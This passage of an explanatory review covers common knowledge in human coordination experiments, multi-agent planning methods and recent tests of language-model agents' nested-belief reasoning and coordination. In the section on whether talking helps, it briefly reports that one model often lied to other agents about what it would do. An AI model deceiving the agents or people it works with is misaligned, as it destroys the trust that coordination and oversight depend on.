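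The payoffs mattered less than they should in theory. With the payoffs above, the baker gains from making hot dogs only if the probability that the butcher joins in is above 10/11, or about 91%. If 85% cooperate, her expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, less than the 1 she could earn alone. So people seem to have treated the announcement as a good enough reason to cooperate, without checking whether the odds justified it. Changing the payoffs also made little difference in the two-person experiments.

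Krafft and colleagues used these data to compare four models of how people decide. In the best-fitting model, which they call *matched p-belief*, people try to coordinate with a probability equal to the highest p for which they think the good price is common p-belief. To apply this model, Krafft and colleagues had to turn the story into probabilities, so they assumed that a quarter of days are good for hot dogs and that a person who isn't aware of something had an even chance of being aware of it.

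The model then predicts cooperation rates of 25%, 50%, 50% and 100% in the four conditions. The middle two are the same because common p-belief depends on the lowest probability in the chain of beliefs. With secondary knowledge, the butcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the baker has heard the price. With tertiary knowledge, the 50% chance appears one step further along the chain.

The best-fitting level-k model with maximising players predicts that nobody tries with private knowledge and everybody tries in the other three conditions. A model of perfect maximisers predicts that people try only with the loudspeaker. Both predictions are far too extreme, since about half of people tried with shared knowledge. A model that combines limited depth with probabilistic choice fit almost as well overall as matched p-belief, but it didn't predict equal rates in the two middle conditions.

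This is suggestive evidence at best, as Krafft and colleagues acknowledge. They had only four averages to fit and no separate data for testing. They chose the proportion of good days partly because it fitted better than one half, and that proportion directly sets the 25% prediction for private knowledge. The equality of the middle conditions doesn't depend on that choice and is the strongest evidence for the model.

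### The canteen dilemma

Thomas's experiments used a story that stated which level of knowledge was missing, but participants in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) had to work it out for themselves. Two colleagues arrive by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. The worst result is if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

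Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether the other came at 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows both are early enough, but the other may have arrived at 8:50 and be unsure of that. Each additional ten minutes earlier adds one more level of knowledge. Even at 8:10, the chain of possible arrival times reaches 9:00 in five steps, so it is never common knowledge that both have time for coffee.

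Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online to play up to ten rounds, and 122 students to play up to thirty. The online players started with a bonus of $10 and lost part of it each round. Meeting in the canteen cost least, and meeting in the offices cost a little more. Failing to meet could cost up to $9.21, depending on how confident the player had said they were. Two players who always went to their offices and always said they were confident would each have kept $9.80. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left.

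Nearly everyone who arrived at 8:30 or earlier went to the canteen, as did about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 and about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The rates for 8:40 and 8:50 hardly changed over the rounds. Pairs who arrived at 8:40 and 8:50, or at 8:50 and 9:00, failed to meet almost half the time.

Bolander and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning, since always going to the office is the only strategy that never risks a mismatch. But the choices were mostly sensible given what other people did. At 8:40, the other player had around a 70% chance of going to the canteen. The penalty for a mismatch was the same in either place, so a player did better to go to the canteen too. At 8:50 the chance was close to one half, which may be why people split evenly.

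Going to the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00 is an equilibrium. At 8:50, a player who expects the other to follow this rule is as likely to miss the other player in the canteen as in the office, and a successful meeting costs her less in the canteen. As in the version of the mail game where both players lose from a mismatch, doubt at 8:50 doesn't have to spread to 8:40 and 8:30. The players would have earned much more if they had all always gone to their offices, but no player could have brought this about alone.

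The clearer evidence of error is what people said afterwards. Bolander and colleagues asked them what time two coworkers could agree on beforehand as early enough to go safely to the canteen. About three quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% chose the correct answer, "There is no such time". When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. As Bolander and colleagues note, some of them may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, so the answers about a safe time are better evidence that people mistook several levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge.

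### Judging what other people know

Acting on a public signal doesn't require thinking about what others know. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without knowing that other corals can see it. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly what two characters knew about each other's knowledge.

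In their first study, 60 people read short stories. In one, Edward and his neighbour Sally are talking in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally learns of the crash by phone from her roommate, who tells her that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. In a third, the roommate also tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". These thoughts had up to six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

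When the two characters had seen an event together, people were on average 87.7% certain that Edward knew about the event, 76.2% certain for two layers of knowledge, 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. Their certainty fell only slightly as the sentences became harder to follow. In the other versions, they were much less certain about the deeper layers, though still more certain than the stories justified.

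De Freitas and colleagues also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers of knowledge, which nobody could be expected to follow. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with: one who thought the characters had this knowledge however many layers there were, one who thought they didn't, and one who thought there was no way to tell. When the event was public, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew what the other had seen.

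A second study, with 57 people, used cartoons of two security guards who see somebody spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other see the spill, 89.5% of participants agreed that the guards had knowledge of any depth. When each guard saw the spill from behind a bookshelf and couldn't see the other, 17.5% agreed. Even two of the three researchers mistakenly assumed, while designing the study, that one-sided information gave a character two levels of knowledge, until the third noticed the error.

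Together with the loudspeaker results, this is good evidence that people distinguish public events from other ways of learning the same fact, and that they infer many layers of knowledge from public events without working through each one. It fits the public-event definition of common knowledge better than the infinite-list definition. It doesn't show that people have a separate mental category that exactly matches the formal concept, since a strong but graded sense that something is public would produce much the same answers. Krafft and colleagues' best model is graded, and De Freitas and colleagues count credible common belief as "common knowledge".

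People mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge less often when they can easily see what is missing. About one person in five made the error when a story or cartoon showed that one character couldn't see the other. In the canteen game, where the missing level was several steps away and nobody pointed it out, nearly everyone made it. The students in the canteen experiments, some of whom had already studied reasoning about other people's knowledge, did somewhat better than the online players, but most of them also went to the canteen at 8:40.

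## How do designers of multi-agent systems plan without full common knowledge?

The colleagues in the canteen game each had to guess what rule the other was following. An engineer who builds a team of robots can remove that doubt by writing every robot's plan in advance and storing all the plans in each robot. But once the robots start work, they will see different things, so each has to act without knowing everything the others have seen.

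Engineers model this situation as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in some state, and each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions and chance determine the next state and a reward, which the whole team shares. An agent's *policy* gives its action after every possible sequence of observations, and the designer wants the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. Unlike Rowena and Colin, no agent risks bearing the loss from a mismatch alone, because the reward is shared.

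### Why each plan depends on the others

A lone agent can condense everything it has observed into one probability distribution over the states of the world, then work backwards from the last step to find the best action for each distribution. This method fails with two agents, i and j, because the value of i's action depends on what j does, which depends on j's observations and policy. So i needs probabilities for j's observations as well as for the state. The best policy for j depends in turn on what i might have observed, and so on to higher levels of reasoning about each other.

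One way to cut this short is to fix j's policy and find i's best reply, then fix i's policy and improve j's, and repeat until neither changes. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call the result *person-by-person optimal* and warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. In the game with the numbers from 1 to 8, "both always stay" is person-by-person optimal even after the public announcement, since neither agent gains by going alone, yet each expects 5/8 if both go whenever the number is in E.

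Trying every combination of policies takes far too long. In a five-step task with two possible observations and two actions, each agent has 2^31 policies (about two billion), so two agents have about 4.6 × 10^18 combinations. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) note in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that finding even a nearly optimal combination is *NEXP-complete*. No method can therefore always do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

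### A coordinator who sees only what everyone sees

Mahajan and Mannan explain why common knowledge is the natural starting point. For every agent to work out the team's plan from the same calculation, the inputs must be common knowledge among them, in Aumann's sense. But agents who acted on common knowledge alone would waste their private observations. The calculation therefore has to produce instructions for choosing actions based on private observations, not the actions themselves.

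Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, present a general method called the *common-information approach*. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately know. The agent then takes the action assigned to what it does know. Since the coordinator is a single decision-maker with perfect memory, single-agent methods apply. The coordinator assigns probabilities to the state of the world and every agent's private information.

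The coordinator uses only what all the agents know, so each agent can run its own copy and get the same prescriptions, and nobody has to build a separate coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan for the agents corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice versa, so the method can find the best plan.

In their smallest example, two agents both see one shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can see four different pairs of bits, so it has 2^4 = 16 policies, and the designer has 16 × 16 = 256 combinations to compare. The coordinator instead picks, for each value of the shared bit, a rule for each agent that maps its private bit to an action. Each agent has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs of rules. The two values of the shared bit can be handled separately, so the coordinator has only 32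 pairs to compare.

### Two devices on one channel

Mahajan and Mannan work through an example in which two devices share a radio channel. At each step, a device receives a new packet with probability 0.3, and can store only one. Only the device itself knows whether it has a packet. If exactly one device transmits while the channel is free, the packet gets through and the team earns a reward of 1. Each attempt reduces the team's reward by 0.1. If both transmit, both fail. Afterwards, both devices see who transmitted and, if either did, whether the channel was free.

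The record of transmissions is common information, and the contents of each device's store are private. A prescription for a device is either "send if you have a packet" or "wait". The coordinator doesn't know which devices have packets but can calculate the probability that each one does. A device whose store was empty one step ago has a packet with probability 0.3. If it then waits for a step, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

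Suppose the channel was free a moment ago, so that it is still free with probability 0.75. The team's expected earnings at this step are:

| First device has a packet | Second device has a packet | Only the first may send | Both may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.255 |
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.332 | 0.297 |

In the first row, a collision is unlikely enough to give both devices permission to send. In the second, it is better to give permission only to the device that has waited longer. Mahajan and Mannan's optimal plan, which also accounts for future rewards, assigns permission the same way in these cases.

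The coordinator's two probabilities contain everything relevant that the devices can jointly infer about each other, so neither device has to think through what the other believes about it. They depend on both devices knowing the prescriptions. If a device with permission to send stays silent, both can conclude that its store was empty, just as a Hanabi player can learn about her own hand from a hint if she knows her partner's strategy.

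The method assumes that the devices share the record and count the same steps. If one device missed a piece of feedback, its copy of the coordinator could start to give prescriptions that differ from the other copy's. Halpern and Moses's result implies that no real network can rule this out completely, so the designer has to decide, as with the muddy children, whether the simpler model is good enough for the task.

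### Using only public knowledge

The coordinator also has many prescriptions to choose from. With two agents who each have five actions and ten possible private situations, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations at a single step. The number grows as the agents share less information.

Working out what is common knowledge can take a lot of computation too, so Sokota and colleagues use only *public knowledge*, the part of common knowledge that everyone receives openly, such as the moves in a card game. If two agents' sensors both report whether a number is odd, and both agents know this about the sensors, the answer is common knowledge but not public. Leaving out such knowledge makes the search larger, but it doesn't rule out the best plan, because prescriptions can still use the answer as part of each agent's private information.

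Sokota and colleagues compared methods on six very small games modelled on Hanabi. A basic learning method that chose prescriptions from public knowledge solved all six. Five methods in which each agent learned its own policy solved between one and four games each.

Scaling this approach to larger games has meant not always finding the best plan. The Bayesian action decoder, from 2019, used neural networks to choose prescriptions and played full two-player Hanabi well, but it missed the best plan in games small enough to solve by brute force. Sokota and colleagues' method, CAPI, considers a limited number of promising prescriptions at each step. It found the best plan in most runs of two games with up to tens of thousands of states, but it can't handle games as large as Hanabi.

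In a paper from the same period, Adam Lerer and colleagues instead designed agents that start from an agreed policy and search for better moves during play. All the agents run the same search on their common knowledge when the computation is feasible, and otherwise follow the agreed policy. The system averaged 24.61 points out of 25 in two-player Hanabi.

### Coordinating as a group, as a pair or alone

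Agents can have common knowledge without any announcement. If two robots can see each other and know how far each can see, each can work out part of what the other sees, and the objects both can see are common knowledge between them. A third robot watching from outside their range does not share this common knowledge, even if it sees the same objects.

Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a method called MACKRL. The team's policy is a tree, with the whole group at the top, pairs below it and individuals at the bottom. With three agents, A, B and C, a decision takes up to three steps:

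- Each agent applies the same rule to whatever is common knowledge among all three, which may be nothing, and so picks the same pairing, such as A with B and C alone.
- A and B each apply their pair's rule to what is common knowledge between the two of them. The rule either gives an action for each of them or hands control to the individuals.
- An agent acting alone uses everything it has observed.

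A pair of agents has at least as much common knowledge as any larger group that contains it, and a single agent has the most information. Moving down the tree therefore gives the agents more information but less certainty about one another's actions. They learn from experience when this trade-off is worthwhile. They train together with full information, but afterwards each can run its part of the tree without communicating.

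In a simple test, a coin toss decided which of two payoff tables applied to a pair of agents. Each agent saw the result 75% of the time. Sometimes the result was common knowledge between them, and otherwise each saw it or missed it independently. Agents that learned separately did equally well however often the result was common knowledge, while agents that used only common knowledge did better the more often it was. MACKRL matched the separate learners when nothing was common knowledge, matched the agents that used only common knowledge when everything was, and beat both in between. Its results worsened only gradually when the agents were sometimes wrong about whether the result was common knowledge.

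They also tested the method in small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each unit sees only its surroundings. On three maps, with five, three and eight units a side, MACKRL learned faster and won more often than a similar method without common knowledge. It also learned faster than QMIX, the best method at the time, but its final win rate was about the same.

The StarCraft results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues showed that units trained with a well-tuned standard method, each acting only on its own observations, could win almost every battle on such maps. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues found that on many of the benchmark's maps, units could win a fair number of battles by following a fixed script that ignored what they saw. Since the units have common knowledge of the script and the clock from the start, these maps are a weak test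 of whether agents can find and use common knowledge during play.

### Planners that limit nested beliefs

All these methods assume that one designer chooses every agent's policy. A car that shares the road with other firms' cars has to predict agents whose policies it doesn't know. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed the *interactive POMDP* for this case. An agent has beliefs about the state of the world and about possible models of the other agent, each of which includes that agent's own beliefs. To keep these nested beliefs from going on forever, the framework gives each agent a level, much as level-k models of human players do. A level-0 agent treats the other's actions as noise.

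The planner must solve each model of the other agent before it can choose its own action, and each of those models may contain further models. With ten models at each level, a level-3 agent may have to solve around a thousand ordinary planning problems.

*Epistemic planning* handles goals that are themselves about knowledge, such as "Alice learns the code, and Bob doesn't know that she has". A planner searches for a sequence of actions and messages that achieves the goal, and tracks who can rule out what with graphs like the cube in the hats puzzle. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that, with several agents and unlimited nesting of knowledge, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, by Bolander, Alessandro Burigana and Marco Montali, therefore describes a planner that ignores differences between situations that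 show up only beyond b levels of knowledge. It starts with a low b and raises it until it finds a plan.

In the hats puzzle, "at least one hat is red" is already level-2 knowledge before the teacher's remark. A planner with b = 2 therefore can't distinguish the situation before the remark from the one after it, and would find no benefit in having the teacher speak. A planner with b = 3 would distinguish them.

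A depth-bounded planner may miss plans that need deeper reasoning, but any plan it finds will work. An interactive planner always chooses an action, but the action may be bad if the other agent doesn't resemble any of its models. Neither planner can distinguish a fact that is common knowledge from one that holds only to the greatest depth it considers.

### Agreeing that the job is over

A team also needs to know when to stop. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque addressed this in *Teamwork* (1991) with their theory of *joint intentions*. The members of a team commit themselves to a goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they can't achieve it, or that they no longer have a reason to pursue it. Cohen and Levesque use "mutual belief" for the endless hierarchy that Lederman calls common belief. A member who privately discovers that the goal is out of reach can't simply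 quit, but has to take on the new goal of making this mutual belief.

The rule addresses a failure that Milind Tambe described in 1997. A company of simulated helicopters waited indefinitely at a holding point for a report from their scout, which had crashed into a hillside. The plan specified what the helicopters should do when the report came, but not how they should establish together that it never would. Tambe's system, STEAM, built the rules of joint intentions into the agents, so they announced when a shared task had ended and watched for the loss of teammates the task depended on. STEAM also weighed the burden of sending a message against the likely harm from a misunderstanding, so the agents didn't announce everything.

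In practice, a STEAM agent treated a message as enough to establish mutual belief. If messages can get lost, the agents face the two generals' problem, and strict joint intentions could never end. Friedenberg and Halpern's action-stamped common belief is one way to weaken the requirement of mutual belief.

### Can language models follow nested beliefs?

Teams of agents built on large language models fit these designs poorly, because nobody writes out their policies and agents from different companies may have to work together. Whether the agents can use common knowledge depends partly on whether they can keep track of who knows what.

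You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, argue that earlier tests made this look easier than it is. A question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers. But if all four people watched the cake move together, that one event settles every layer. Of the four-layer questions in one widely used test, only 2.5% required a different event for each layer. You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer did, and put them to four leading models without asking for step-by-step reasoning:

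| Layers of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot where they couldn't reread the stories, they answered about 9% of the four- and five-layer questions combined correctly. The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy rose further when a model turned the story into an ordered record of who had seen what, and an ordinary program then answered from that record. On five-layer questions, this method was 38.5 percentage points more accurate than the strongest prompting method.

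These scores matter less for coordination than they seem to, because the questions leave out shared events by design, and shared events normally give people common knowledge without layer-by-layer reasoning. An agent that fails at four layers of reasoning might still recognise a public event.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested something closer to this. Two copies of a model each received a profession and a list of four words, and had to pick the same word without communicating. One word suited each profession, one loosely suited both, and one was a common word unrelated to either. The best choice depended on who knew what:

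- If both know both professions, they should pick the word that loosely suits both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should pick the second player's word.
- If neither knows, both should pick the unrelated word.

In each case, the instructions told both players who knew what. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two cases. Most of the others succeeded in about 20–30% of games in the second, often because the first player forgot that the second didn't know her profession. When neither knew, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. The models' written reasoning often confused what a player knew privately with what both knew. Twelve of the fourteen models were open ones with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about small models than about the leading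 ones.

An agent can use shared information without using the fact that it is shared. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers gave two players the same stories and then had them give clues about picture cards. The players did better if they gave clues that only their partner could understand. Gemini 2.5 Pro often drew its clues from the stories, while GPT-5 rarely did. But Gemini's advantage seems to have come from having the stories in its context, not from realising that its partner had read them too.

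### When agents have no shared convention

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study agents that meet with no agreed convention. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10, and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also turn a light on or off without penalty, but the players have never agreed what the light means.

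If Bob always guesses, turning on the light is better than removing the wall only if Alice thinks he is more than 75% likely to interpret it as she intends. With no convention, she has no reason to think so. Gemini 3 Pro still turned the light on for a cat, calling this the usual meaning, while GPT-5.2 read the same signal as a dog, which it took to be the natural convention. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5%, and GPT-5.2 turned the light on whatever the animal was, so the signal carried no information.

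GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine tasks. More capable models weren't reliably better. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the best plan in the animal game. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

Large language models agree to some extent on which choices stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in games that reward matching choices. The models often coordinated well, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on cultural nuance.

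To solve this problem, Hayler and colleagues give every agent a short statement of general principles for coordinating. With it, the agents consistently chose the guaranteed 5 in the animal game, and their scores improved across a range of other tasks. The statement plays the same role as the plans that an engineer stores in every robot, but it can cover games that its writers have never seen. It works only if the agents' makers agree to use the same one.

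### Does talking help?

Agents who can talk could, in principle, create common knowledge by talking. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that groups of models cooperated 59% of the time without messages and 92% with public messages, whether or not they also had private ones. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95%, but Qwen's reached only 62%, and Qwen often lied about what it would do. Agents used public messages to set norms, which they then followed, and private messages to make side deals. These results don't show that common knowledge caused the increase, since messages also let agents make promises and threats.

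In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number when none of them cared which. Every agent could message all the others in each round. The groups often failed even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls or timeouts, not agreement on a bad number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures when fewer than a third of the agents misbehave, a condition under which a classical algorithm guarantees agreement. Both results suggest that designers should use a fixed protocol for reaching agreement instead of leaving it to conversation.

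Agents can also spend a conversation on what they all already know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a test adapted from social psychology, in which all the agents share some facts and each also holds facts of its own. No agent can find the right answer alone, but a single agent with all the facts can. Human groups in these tests spend most of their time on the shared facts and often miss the answer, and according to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models make many of the same mistakes. Like the two people who each saw one coin, the group members can easily agree without sharing the useful information.

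Models also have trouble inferring a group's common ground from a record of its conversation. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), the best models did this perfectly for a group so confused that its members shared almost nothing, but they had difficulty identifying what was shared in groups with substantial common ground.

Few studies test directly whether a group of models has common knowledge. Tianqi Song and colleagues propose one in a workshop collection that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) published as *ToM4AI 2026*. Several agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. Song and colleagues would count the group as having approximate common knowledge of the colour when three things held:

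- the agents' beliefs agreed, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs;
- they had told each other so;
- nobody changed their mind for three turns.

They expect agents to do best when the prompt asks them to state what the others believe, but they report no results yet.

The proposed test might miss common knowledge or find it where there is none. It checks only two levels of belief, so it couldn't distinguish common knowledge from the shared knowledge of the canteen players. The agents would also all read the same transcript. If they knew this about one another, the first message naming the colour would already be a public event, and saying "I know that you know" would add nothing. A better test, modelled on the loudspeaker experiment, would give the agents the same fact either in a shared transcript or in separate private messages and check whether they act differently.
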